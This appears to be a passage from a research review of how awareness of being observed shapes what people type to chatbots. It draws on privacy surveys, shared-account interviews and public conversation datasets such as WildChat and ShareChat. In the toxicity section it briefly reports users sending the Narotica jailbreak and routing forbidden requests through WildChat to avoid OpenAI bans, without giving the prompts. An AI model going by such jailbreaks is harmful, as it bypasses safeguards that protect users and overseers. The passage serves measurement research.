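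Many users also misunderstand what the privacy settings do. In the same survey, 36.0% thought that opting out of training would make the model lose what it had already learned from their chats, and another 10.0% thought that opting out would have no effect. About three quarters expected deleted chats to be permanently erased right away, although OpenAI normally kept them for 30 days. Users who trust the delete button can write frankly and then delete the chat, which may therefore never reach a researcher's sample. Those who think that companies never really delete anything would have to leave out whatever they want to keep private before sending a message, so their logs may be less candid.

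All these figures come from surveys, which have their own observer effect. Only 6% of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed said they discussed sexual or erotic subjects with ChatGPT. The researchers note that their participants reported much less sexual role-play than studies of chatbot logs have found. The log studies may cover different users and services, but some respondents probably also preferred not to mention such conversations. Respondents could also exaggerate how careful they are, for example by saying they read a privacy policy because it sounds responsible.

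### What users do when researchers watch

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, the study mentioned in the first section, observed ten computer science students as they worked through assigned tasks in a simulated version of ChatGPT, such as summarizing emails or finding a clause in a housing contract. In the first session, none of them touched the settings for training and memory, although both were available from the profile icon.

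In the second session, a panel flagged names, addresses, Social Security numbers and similar details before a message was sent. Three students anonymized everything it flagged, five anonymized some of it, and two sent all of it unchanged. Five turned off training, memory or both. Several noticed or suspected that the documents contained sensitive details the panel had not flagged, such as a bank account number, but only one looked for them and removed them. Another student stopped anonymizing after turning off training and memory, explaining that the company had promised not to train on the content.

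Every student did the session without the panel first, so growing familiarity with the chatbot may explain some of the change. The tasks also set what the students wrote about, so the study could detect a missing name but not a subject that someone would have avoided altogether. Avoided subjects matter more when researchers count topics.

Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, studied what people share when the privacy risk is low. They built a chatbot that sent nothing to an outside AI company and promised participants that their answers would be anonymous. Participants answered its questions about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine, and answered similar questions about another of these topics in an online form. The researchers scored each answer from 0, for revealing nothing sensitive, to 2, for giving more than the question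 asked for. Most of the 41 people in the analysis were students or staff at a university.

The researchers judged that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks and that 27% did not understand how chatbot companies handle data. Participants who knew more about privacy were not consistently more careful, and some of the more expert users did too little to protect themselves. Knowledge may still affect behavior, because people who understand privacy have good reason to be less careful when a chatbot keeps their data local and anonymous. The study's chatbot promised to do this, but no comparison group used it without the promise, so the study can't show how much more people shared because of it. Few people would hide details such as what they eat for breakfast even without the promise.

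### The privacy paradox

Researchers call it the privacy paradox when people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. A survey by Tran and colleagues seems to be a clear example. Respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, and 82% rated them sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 27% mental health. If concern had no effect on what people type, there would be little reason to worry about an observer effect in the logs.

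The survey doesn't support that conclusion. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an illness has good reason to call the conversation sensitive, so the two answers may be consistent. "Health or wellness" also covers mundane questions, such as those about vitamins. Daniel Solove, a legal scholar whom Ive and colleagues cite among the critics of the paradox, argues that people's decisions about a particular risk needn't contradict their general attitudes to privacy, because the two are different.

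More importantly, people can share sensitive things, as the paradox describes, and still hold back some of what they would say if nobody could see. The observer effect concerns what they hold back. For example, a person can tell a chatbot about her depression but leave out that she has thought about suicide. DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as a friend, parent or doctor. Many people are therefore franker with a chatbot than with people they know, but they might be franker still with a chatbot that kept no record.

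Worried people may still share for several reasons, which lead to different predictions about the logs. They may not know who can read their chats, in which case news about it should make them more careful. They may know and have decided that the help is worth the risk, a trade-off researchers call the privacy calculus. They would then hold back only if the risk grew or the help became less useful. Or they may have given up on protecting their privacy. One of the British participants said that even people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". Someone who thinks this way has little reason to react to more news about who can read chats.

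*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analyzed 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. Some users asked others how companies handled their data, some said the benefits outweighed the risks, and some saw no point in resisting. Others took precautions such as removing personal details, deleting chats or running a model on their own computer. The study did not estimate how common each attitude is among chatbot users in general.

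### Differences between users and over time

Low awareness probably means little distortion for common subjects in a month without alarming news. Most people had not heard of staff reading chats, few took precautions, and most of the students ignored privacy until the panel reminded them.

The average user may tell us little about people who raise rare and sensitive subjects, since those with something to hide have the most reason to find out who might be reading. Malki and colleagues found a hint of this in their survey, where people who used chatbots for health advice had 11.5 times the odds of believing that hackers could leak chats. But nearly everyone surveyed believed this, so the estimate depends on about 13 people who did not. Users may also be thinking of readers these surveys hardly cover, such as a partner who shares the account.

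Precautions also differed between groups. People who used several chatbots had about 2.5 times the odds of other users of removing sensitive details from their prompts, and people who used chatbots for work had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. The gaps were even larger for opting out of training, but only 15 people in the survey had opted out, so those estimates are very rough. Participants under 25 had about a fifth the odds of removing sensitive details compared with those aged 25 to 34. Women were less willing than men to share their sexual orientation or spending, although they were no more aware of the risks or concerned about them, so awareness can't explain all the differences between groups.

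Differences like these can create false comparisons. Suppose that 2% of conversations in each of two age groups concern drug use, but a classifier misses 40% of the older group's drug conversations because they are carefully worded, and only 10% of the younger group's. The measured shares would be 1.2% and 1.8%, so younger people would appear to ask about drugs 50% more often than older people. These numbers are invented because no one has measured how much each group's wording affects a classifier.

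Awareness also changes over time. Ali and colleagues used a classifier to identify 30,240 posts about security or privacy among those they had collected, which dated from December 2022 to July 2024. They listed 38 events, such as product launches and data leaks, and used an interrupted time series, as Penney had, to compare daily posts in the seven weeks before and after each one. Posts about personal data and the platform's security increased after a bug in March 2023 showed some people the titles of other users' conversations. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that month brought more discussion of privacy law, and reports in April that Samsung employees had leaked company data to ChatGPT increased worry about confidential work.

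These events' seven-week windows overlap, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The researchers also counted posts instead of calculating privacy's share of all posts, so a rush of new members after a big story could raise the numbers without anyone becoming more worried. Posting about a leak also doesn't show that someone chats differently. Some users said they used sensitive data only with models running on their own machines, which leaves no record in a company's logs. Discussion of this option grew after Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023.

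Later news gave people more reasons to think about who might see their chats. In June 2025, some users criticized OpenAI after learning that a court order had made it keep chats they had deleted, VentureBeat reported. In August, researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. If such events made users more careful, those who follow technology news may have changed their behavior first.

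## Shared accounts: writing where other people can look

People who share a chatbot account can see that others might read their chats, because the sidebar lists the titles of everyone's recent conversations and anyone who logs in can open them. The likely reader is also a particular person, often a sister or a colleague, whose opinion may matter more than an unknown contractor's. If being observed changes what people type to a chatbot, the change should be easy to find in shared accounts. Song and colleagues, whose Korean study supplied several earlier examples, asked people who share accounts how they deal with this lack of privacy.

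### The survey and the interviews

The researchers first recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media posts and online university communities, then let the survey spread from person to person (snowball sampling). They received 267 responses and removed 23, which should leave 244, although the paper reports 245. The average respondent was 34, and three quarters mainly used ChatGPT. Respondents most often shared accounts with family members (45%), followed by friends (26%) and coworkers (23%), while 8% shared with strangers. About a fifth did not know how many people used the account.

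Of the 36 people interviewed, 20 came from the survey and 16 through referrals. The researchers split the survey answers and interview transcripts into short segments and labeled each by theme. To check the labels, they measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were 0.78 for the survey and 0.79 for the main interview themes. These scores show that the coders interpreted the answers similarly, but they don't measure whether the answers were accurate.

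The sample does not represent Koreans who share accounts, let alone chatbot users in general. The interview guide also included a direct question about whether people had ever changed or deleted something because others might see it, which encourages them to offer an example. Most importantly, the researchers did not look at any logs. They had only people's accounts of what they wrote, deleted or moved, so they could not compare a shared account with a private one to see how much was missing.

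### Watching and being watched

Most groups had some idea that members should leave each other's chats alone. Of the 91 survey segments about rules for sharing, 57 concerned privacy, including "If you ask a sensitive question, delete it yourself". Few people had discussed these rules, and a married couple who shared an account gave opposite answers about whether they could read each other's chats.

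Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's conversations, in some cases after agreeing not to. Some were curious, and some wanted to see whether anyone else was using the account. One monitored a younger sister's use. A mother found what her child had written about his feelings after a scolding and wished she had not read it. Because many interviewees came through referrals, 30 out of 36 is not a reliable rate for everyone who shares an account. Some of the other six may also have looked without admitting it.

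Song and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who read others' chats realize that others can read theirs, and become more careful. Some also peeked to check whether others were following the rules, even though checking meant breaking the rules themselves. The account is plausible, and one interviewee compared the experience to looking in a mirror. But the researchers interviewed people at a single point in time, so they can't show that looking came before caution. People who worry about their own privacy might also be more likely to check what others are doing.

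The sidebar reminds users at every login that other people can see what they write, so the effect of being observed has less chance to fade than it did in the studies that filmed people. Self-censorship from embarrassment is therefore probably near its highest in shared accounts, and these accounts are probably a poor guide to how people write in their own.

### What each response does to a log

Some interviewees avoided subjects, as people do on social media, and others changed their tone. One used "more formal, polite language" because the other person on the account could see every word. A change in tone would not affect a count of topics, but it would affect a study of how people talk to chatbots or how upset they sound.

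People also held back harmless things. One account owner had seen colleagues ask about personal worries and personality types, but avoided both topics because the account was shared with siblings and acquaintances. The same person then added, "Even if I weren't sharing, I probably still wouldn't", which casts doubt on that explanation. Such conflicting explanations are a problem for any study that relies on what people say about themselves.

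Other interviewees deleted chats or used temporary ones. A researcher who finds many deletions in a shared account can't assume that the writers had something to hide, because someone else may have deleted their chats. One owner claimed the right to delete anything because they paid for the subscription, and several survey respondents saw a need for a rule against deleting other people's work.

When people move private questions to a separate free account, the questions still exist but appear to come from another user. The interviewee who deleted everything from a shared work account, a team leader the paper calls P05, also used a free account for most personal matters and polished English-practice requests for others to see. P05 is therefore the paper's main example of all three responses. The paper does not count how many interviewees responded in each way, so its examples give little indication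 of how common each response is.

Some people who share an account write to impress the others, which adds material to the log. One owner said that "part of me actually wants others to see it," and another interviewee hoped the others would reuse the answers. After a quarrel, a man asked the chatbot whether his girlfriend wasn't the one at fault. She read the message and challenged him. Song and colleagues treat this as writing with an audience in mind, although the quotation doesn't show that he meant her to see it. If he did, the message was partly meant for her, but a classifier would still label it a request for relationship advice.

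Interviewees also copied each other. One began introducing themselves to the chatbot by field of study after seeing a mathematician do so, and another learned to give exact lengths when asking for shorter text. Similar prompts in one account may come from several people who have read each other's chats, so researchers should not treat them as independent evidence of how people write.

### Why strangers can be easier to share with

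Some interviewees preferred to share accounts with strangers. One used a service that groups customers and sends them login details, and had turned down a friend's suggestion that four of them share an account. "With close friends, I became more self-conscious, almost shy," this person said. Another was more comfortable sharing with a brother's work acquaintance than with the brother.

A stranger who reads an embarrassing question can't connect it to anyone they know, and the user won't have to face them later. But a stranger may be more likely to misuse a birthdate or an address. Interviewees who shared casually with people they knew were especially careful about personal trivia, whereas those who split the cost worried more about leaking personal data. These two worries resemble the embarrassment and the fear of consequences that Tourangeau and Yan described, and sharing with strangers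 reduces the first without removing the second. The interviewee who felt shy with friends still worried about someone seeing the questions.

In a log study, the number of people who share an account is a poor measure of how guarded they are. An accountant who drinks before work might ask about his drinking on an account he shares with five strangers, leaving out his name and employer, but never mention it on one he shares with his wife.

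### Several people in one account, and one person in several

Researchers often count accounts as if each belonged to one person. Suppose that 2% of people ask a chatbot about a drinking problem in a given year. If three unrelated people share an account, the chance that at least one of them asks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one account in ten is shared this way and the rest have a single user, about 2.4% of all accounts will contain such a question. A researcher who reads this as the share of people who ask will overstate that share by about a fifth.

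Self-censorship works against this error but may not cancel it. If half the people who would have asked the question keep quiet on a shared account, about 3% of shared accounts still contain it, compared with 2% of accounts with one frank user. The shared accounts would look less guarded even though their users were hiding more. These figures are illustrative. Song and colleagues excluded people who did not share accounts, so their survey can't show how common sharing is.

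Sharing also interferes with studies that follow users over time or group them by age. When the messages on an account shift from spreadsheets to a breakup, someone else may be using it temporarily. A child who writes on a parent's account will pass a filter based on the age the parent gave, such as the one Chatterji and colleagues used to exclude minors.

Someone like P05 creates the opposite problem, because they would appear in the logs as two users, one businesslike and one personal. If both accounts are in the sample, a count of messages by topic may still be right, but any description of a typical user will be wrong. Splitting use this way could also distort comparisons between free and paid accounts. People tend to share paid subscriptions to save money, and if they take their private questions to free accounts, paying customers will seem to have fewer personal problems than they do.

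### A speech aid that stored every message

Self-censorship can also happen without anyone else on the account. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher uses their own experience as the evidence. The lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has a speech impairment and talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. For seven months from November 2024, he typed his everyday conversations in an app that kept every message, so that the team could train a language model to suggest words in his style. The app stored 19,764 messages in 247 threads.

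During the first two weeks, Weinberg noticed that he was censoring himself more and more. He swore less, avoided gossiping with the doorman and dropped some of his darker jokes. He had not decided to do this, and compared it to watching one's language around children. Once, when he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbor, he went back to the notes app he had used before to keep the conversation out of the new app's log.

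A single case is enough to show that storing messages can change what someone says even when nobody is reading along. Here the changes were small shifts in tone and an occasional conversation moved elsewhere. One case can't show how many people would react this way or how strongly. Weinberg was also an unusual subject because he had helped design the study and kept a diary about its effects on him. He sometimes held back because he did not want the model to repeat his words later, which is a different worry from being read. Weinberg and colleagues did not compare the stored messages with earlier ones, so the only evidence of a change is his own impression. He did not become entirely polite, since an automatic filter later removed 269 messages as potentially offensive.

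### Employers and schools

Researchers have measured behavior at work directly, and the results depend on what the employer rewards. For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained everything that about 5,000 employees of a Chinese medical-device company typed to its internal AI assistant. From April 2025, the company required each of them to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. A classifier labeled 31% of the queries as either exact repeats or unrelated to work.

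The company lowered the target to 100 in July. Its branches adopted the change at different times, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average employee's monthly total by about 29 queries, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries hardly changed. The higher target had mostly added padding, which someone studying the log without knowing about the target would have mistaken for demand. The company imposed fines as well as counting queries, so the study can't isolate the effect of being watched. The employees also seem to have cared more about the count than about anyone reading their queries, since they padded their totals with repeated and off-task ones.

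*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which people relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them doing so. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into categories, with an AI system suggesting an answer after each first guess. All of them knew that a personnel specialist would help decide who got more work. Some learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Freelancers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%.

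Almog's experiment is better evidence of an observer effect than the interviews or the company's logs, because it assigned people at random and changed only what the specialist could see. However, it tested whether workers accepted a suggestion, and they had nothing private to type. At most, it suggests that employees who think their manager disapproves of AI will ask a workplace chatbot for less help. The quota shows that employees will ask for more help than they need if their manager counts queries.

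Evidence from schools is weaker. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with AI teaching assistants for programming, 20 of 132 students said they had also used another chatbot. The reasons they gave for this displacement were that the assistant's guidance was inadequate, that it went in circles or that it forgot the context. These reasons don't concern monitoring, but the experiment varied how the assistant taught and what it knew about the student's work, not who could read the chats, so it can't rule out that some students also wanted privacy.

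## WildChat and ShareChat: recorded by agreement or shared afterwards

People who share an account, or whose employer counts their queries, have a particular reader in mind, whereas people in the public research datasets were writing for strangers, if they thought about readers at all. WildChat's users agreed before typing that researchers could publish their chats. ShareChat's users talked to a chatbot in the ordinary way and made a public link afterwards. If people become more guarded when they know they are being recorded, WildChat's conversations should be tamer. Instead, they are the most toxic, and toxicity is the measure researchers have used most. But the groups differ in so many other ways that the comparison is better evidence of who ends up in each dataset than of how recording affects people.

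### How researchers obtained the conversations

To collect WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement that let the researchers collect their messages and technical details about their device, publish this data or share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. A second window then asked them to confirm the statement "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, recorded from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

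*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a free site for trying out language models. Visitors could chat with one of 25 models or put the same question to two of them side by side. The site recorded 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023, and about half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model. Here too, nobody had to register. Visitors consented by accepting terms of use that let the team release their conversations. People often accept such terms without reading them, so visitors were probably less aware of publication here than at WildChat, where they had to confirm it separately.

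ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post on a website of that name. To build ShareChat, a larger and newer collection, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for the addresses of shared chats. They found conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, 72% of them from ChatGPT.

ShareChat's users saw no research notice when they typed, although the companies were storing their chats as usual. Some may still have been writing for an audience. According to Yan and colleagues, people often post links to their chats on X, Reddit and Discord, and someone who wants a funny or shocking answer to post will choose a question likely to produce one. The dataset shows that a chat was shared, but not whether the user already planned to share it when writing it.

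### Does agreeing to be recorded make people behave better?

Yan and colleagues call recording by agreement "forced" sharing. They base their argument that it makes people behave better on the review by McCambridge and colleagues. Almost all of that review's evidence came from health research, so it can't establish how chatbot users react to a consent notice.

ShareChat also acknowledges that sharing afterwards has its own bias, because people probably share the chats they consider appropriate or valuable. It treats the two kinds of dataset as complementary and neither as a true picture of how people use chatbots.

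Their toxicity figures allow a rough test of the argument. A message counts as toxic here if OpenAI's moderation tool flags it for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence or self-harm. The table combines their result for ShareChat with Zhao and colleagues' results for the older datasets.

| Dataset | How researchers got the chats | Period | Conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
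| WildChat, first release | Free access in exchange for consent to publication | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Site for trying and comparing models, consent in the terms of use | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Links that users had shared, found in a web archive | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | Chats that users chose to post | In use by March 2023 | 94,145 | 0.16% |

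WildChat has the highest toxicity rate, about twice ShareChat's, whereas it should have the lowest if consenting to publication made people behave better. WildChat's rate is also about twice ShareChat's when measured with a second detector, Detoxify (8.12% against 4.1%). The mix of services in ShareChat doesn't explain the gap, since the rate for its ChatGPT conversations alone is 2.8%.

The order of the other datasets is less certain. Zhao and colleagues tested only 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which leaves a margin of error of about one percentage point, so that dataset's rate could easily be lower than ShareChat's. The order also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. The tool flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 5.4% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9.4% of those in ShareChat. ShareChat's conversations are more than twice as long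 on average, so each has more chances to contain a flagged message. OpenAI also updated the tool over the years, and Zheng and colleagues found harmful messages that one version or another had missed, so rates calculated at different times may not be comparable.

ShareGPT also weakens the argument. Users chose what to share in both datasets, yet the rate of flagged messages in ShareChat is 18 times that in ShareGPT. Knowing that people shared their chats afterwards evidently does little to predict how toxic a dataset will be.

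Toxicity is also a poor measure of what people hide. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual, and without them the toxicity rate would be about 0.7%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of the flagged conversations had sexual content. If the same proportion holds for individual user messages, about 1.2% of them were toxic in some other way, more than in WildChat. This rough calculation suggests that WildChat stands out for sexual content, not for hostility or violence.

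Much of that sexual content is fiction. Someone who requests an erotic story without giving their name has little to fear from its publication. The accountant who drinks before work has more to lose if someone recognizes him, but the moderation tool would have no reason to flag his question. A dataset could therefore have a high toxicity rate and still lack most of the confessions people would make in private.

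### Why WildChat has the most toxic messages

Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. It may also have made individual users franker, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the dataset. Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, though, because visitors to the LMSYS site didn't register either.

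People also had a practical reason to use WildChat for forbidden requests. *Trust No Bot* points out that anyone who went through WildChat's site did not contact OpenAI directly and might avoid having their own IP address banned. Such users would be accepting WildChat's recording in order to hide from OpenAI, and their requests would move from OpenAI's own service into the dataset.

Links to the chatbots also circulated on several Reddit forums, and Zhao and colleagues warn that people from those forums may be overrepresented. Particular groups of users seem to have influenced the content of both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring the two datasets, revealed a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

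A few persistent users can raise a toxicity rate. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. The most common, Narotica, asks for explicit stories. Only 211 users sent it, but they sent it 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. WildChat has about five conversations per IP address. If 10 people out of 1,000 each made 18 such requests and the other 990 each had five ordinary conversations, 1% of the people would produce 3.5% of the conversations.

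*Trust No Bot* shows that the way conversations are sampled can change which task looks most common. In a random sample of WildChat conversations, it was writing stories. When the researchers took only one conversation per IP address and removed those with duplicate openings, writing stories fell to fifth place, behind explanations, looking up information, writing code and editing text. To estimate what share of people do something, researchers have to count people instead of conversations.

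People also adapt to what a model will do. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged a user's message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, 5.0% of those with GPT-4 and 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. All these users had accepted the same terms, so the terms can't explain the sevenfold difference between the two versions of Vicuna. When users sent flagged messages, Vicuna-33B's replies were also flagged in 95% of the conversations, compared with 30% for GPT-4, so people who wanted explicit text had good reason to choose Vicuna-33B. A few of them could be responsible for its high rate, but the dataset has no user identifiers to check this.

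WildChat's high rate more likely comes from who visited the site and why than from how readily its models complied. WildChat offered only OpenAI's models, and on the LMSYS site, users sent flagged messages in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 and 5.0% of those with GPT-4. WildChat's rate is higher than both, even though it counts single messages, which usually gives a lower figure than counting conversations.

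Visitors to the LMSYS site were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test new models, according to Zheng and colleagues. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls these conversations evaluation sessions and reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. An insult typed to see how a model reacts reveals little about the person who typed it. Some visitors may even have been ruder because they considered themselves testers. Taking part in research would then have had the opposite effect to the one Yan and colleagues describe.

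ShareChat also continues for a year and a half after WildChat's first release ends, and by then many more people were using chatbots for ordinary purposes. Finally, people who share conversations leave out what embarrasses them, and Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's lower toxicity to this.

The evidence suggests that the mix of people who came to WildChat, and a small number of heavy users among them, explain more of its toxicity than the consent screen does. The screen may still have restrained people. Without it, WildChat's toxicity rate might have been 7% or 10%, and some visitors presumably read the agreement and left. To measure the screen's effect, researchers would have to show it to a randomly chosen subset of visitors, which none of these projects did.

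### What people disclosed after agreeing to publication

*Trust No Bot* looked for personal details in about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. A commercial detector found some in more than 70% of them, mostly the names of people and organizations, although Zhao and colleagues had already run a program to remove such details. This figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves, because the detector doesn't distinguish a friend's name from a fictional character's and it labeled some computer code as web addresses. But some of the details it found were serious, including a real passport number.

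The researchers also had GPT-4 label sensitive subjects that such a detector misses, and it found them in almost 15% of the conversations. Health care came up in 4.1%. One person felt lonely because their parents were divorcing, and another asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The researchers checked 20 conversations per subject by hand. After they dropped one category that did worse, the labels were right 87% of the time on average. Their list of subjects was broad and included hobbies and devotion to television shows.

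These people had clicked through two notices about publication and still wrote about private matters. They may have thought nobody could trace an anonymous chat to them, or forgotten the notices by the time they typed. *Trust No Bot* adds that researchers can't know whether users thought they were talking to the tool, the model, the company behind it or the researchers collecting the chats.

WildChat's anonymity removes much of the fear of consequences that Tourangeau and Yan described in surveys. The accountant could ask about his drinking there without logging in, and his employer would have no easy way to find out. He might be more open than on his own ChatGPT account, even though strangers would be able to read the WildChat conversation and would be unlikely to see the one on ChatGPT. If many people reason this way, WildChat would overstate how freely people write when a company knows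 who they are.

*Trust No Bot* ran the same detector on ShareGPT and found a mix of personal details broadly similar to WildChat's. The tasks were very different, with much more explanation, information lookup and coding. This suggests that people choose which chats to share by subject and pay less attention to the names and addresses in them.

### Shared links that appeared in search results

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of shared chats, found personal details less often. It analyzed 100,342 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations from links collected in August 2025, using a language model that identified private information in 8.1% of them. Locations were the most common kind, followed by names and other facts about a person, while health accounted for about 4% of the details. The researchers rated 2.6% of the details as critical,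 such as passwords or the health records of identifiable people.

The two studies used different criteria, so the gap between the 8.1% and the 70% in WildChat doesn't show that sharers were nine times more careful. *Trust No Bot* counted nearly any name, whereas Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to leave out public figures and well-known places and to judge whether a detail was private in its context.

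Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figure of 8.1% a lower bound because people had considered these chats suitable for sharing, so chats that nobody shared might contain more private information. That reasoning is sensible, but the measurement is too uncertain to support the label. Experts checked 200 conversations and judged that half contained private information. The model missed 31 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 14 of the others. If it wrongly flagged 14% of the conversations without private information throughout the collection, those errors alone would exceed the reported 8.1%. The test sample must therefore have been harder to classify than the collection as a whole, so its error rates can't be used to correct the 8.1%, which could be too high or too low.

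In 407 long conversations that contained private information, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may lose sight of privacy as a conversation goes on, which would fit the way people relax in front of a camera. They also suggest, more simply, that solving a problem may require specific details only toward the end. The pattern may not hold for the short exchanges that make up most chatbot use.

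Many of the people in these collections probably did not mean to publish anything. Sharing a chat creates a lasting web address that anyone can open, and Mollaeefar and colleagues report that the companies gave users little guidance about this at first. When it emerged in 2025 that Google was listing shared chats, users protested and the companies worked to remove the links from search results. Other search engines had also listed the chats, and web archives had copied them. The links Mollaeefar and colleagues collected no longer work.

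This weakens the idea that sharers chose what the world could see. Someone who sent a link to a sister chose that conversation for her, and might have picked a different one for the public. Chats shared privately can also be more candid than chats posted for everyone, but researchers can't tell them apart because both have the same kind of address.

News that Google could list shared links may have changed what people share, since it gave them a new reason to keep sensitive chats to themselves or take links down. ShareChat can't show whether this happened on ChatGPT, because its ChatGPT conversations end in August 2025, the month the indexing became widely known. Yan and colleagues are still collecting conversations, so a later release could be compared with the first. But a difference between the two might only mean that people share more carefully, not that they type different things in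 private, or that companies have made links harder for archives to find.

Links also disappear before researchers reach them. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 123,961 links but could retrieve only 102,627 conversations. They attribute the losses to technical failures, changes in company policy and users' privacy settings. If people withdraw links to chats they regret sharing, the most revealing chats are the least likely to remain in the dataset.

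### Comparisons with the companies' own data

A company's logs include people who never agreed to take part in a study or shared a link. Those people may also act differently because they feel observed, but researchers can at least use the logs to check whether the public datasets resemble the use of a mainstream product.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They drew one sample of 175,061 conversations spread evenly over the period and another of every conversation from 11,905 users. A language model labeled each conversation by purpose and subject.

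Some trends went in the same direction in both datasets, but how common each use was differed. Requests for the chatbot to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of conversations on Copilot and from 22.8% to 55.3% on WildChat. Lookups of simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2% on Copilot and from 32.2% to 16.6% on WildChat. More complex research questions became more common on Copilot but less common on WildChat.

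Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that WildChat does not represent typical use. Even people who visited it on only a few days wrote like enthusiasts. Programming made up 14.5% of their conversations and creative writing 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among occasional Copilot users. WildChat's overall mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional ones, with Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.19 and 0.28 respectively (zero means the distributions are identical).

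These gaps don't measure the effect of WildChat's consent notice. Copilot was attached to a search engine, which would explain many of the lookups, and the two datasets cover different dates. Hicke and Tomlinson also didn't separate sensitive conversations from others.

The datasets agree more closely about how individuals behave over time. On both services, people mostly kept the habits they started with, and most of the overall change on Copilot came from new users who wrote differently. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) similarly found that people settled on their ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations. They studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, separating the task in each opening message from the wording around it.

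If people relaxed as they got used to being recorded, their chats might gradually become more varied or personal. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's less active users took up more kinds of tasks over time, while Copilot users took up fewer. The WildChat users may have relaxed, but the increase could also arise because different people sometimes share an IP address. The results of Zhu and colleagues also raise the possibility, which nobody has tested, that someone who starts out cautious because of a consent screen might stay cautious out of habit long after forgetting the screen.

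Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, sorted 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian users into categories from OpenAI's research so that they could compare them with OpenAI Signals, the usage figures the company publishes. There was some agreement about trends, as self-expression became more common in the Australian conversations and OpenAI's research found that people around the world were increasingly using ChatGPT outside work.

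However, most of the Australian conversations were about work, and most asked the chatbot to produce something rather than give information or advice. Both shares were higher than in OpenAI's global figures. Comparing Australians on WildChat with ChatGPT users worldwide mixes a difference between countries with a difference between datasets. Ma and colleagues also counted academic and technical tasks as work. And if OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts, as the study by Chatterji and colleagues did, they would understate the share of ChatGPT use that is for work.

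### Scripts and missing conversations

WildChat's newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in daily traffic toward the end. Programs, rather than people chatting, seem to have sent large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translating text or picking out names. To avoid most of this traffic, Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. Zheng and colleagues also noticed groups of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts may have submitted in batches.

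Scripts don't behave differently when they are observed, but their traffic affects any percentage calculated from the log. If 1% of human conversations are about a sensitive subject, and scripts that never raise it produce half of the log, the measured share falls to 0.5%. A researcher comparing the months before and after a news story could mistake a burst of automated translation for people becoming more cautious.

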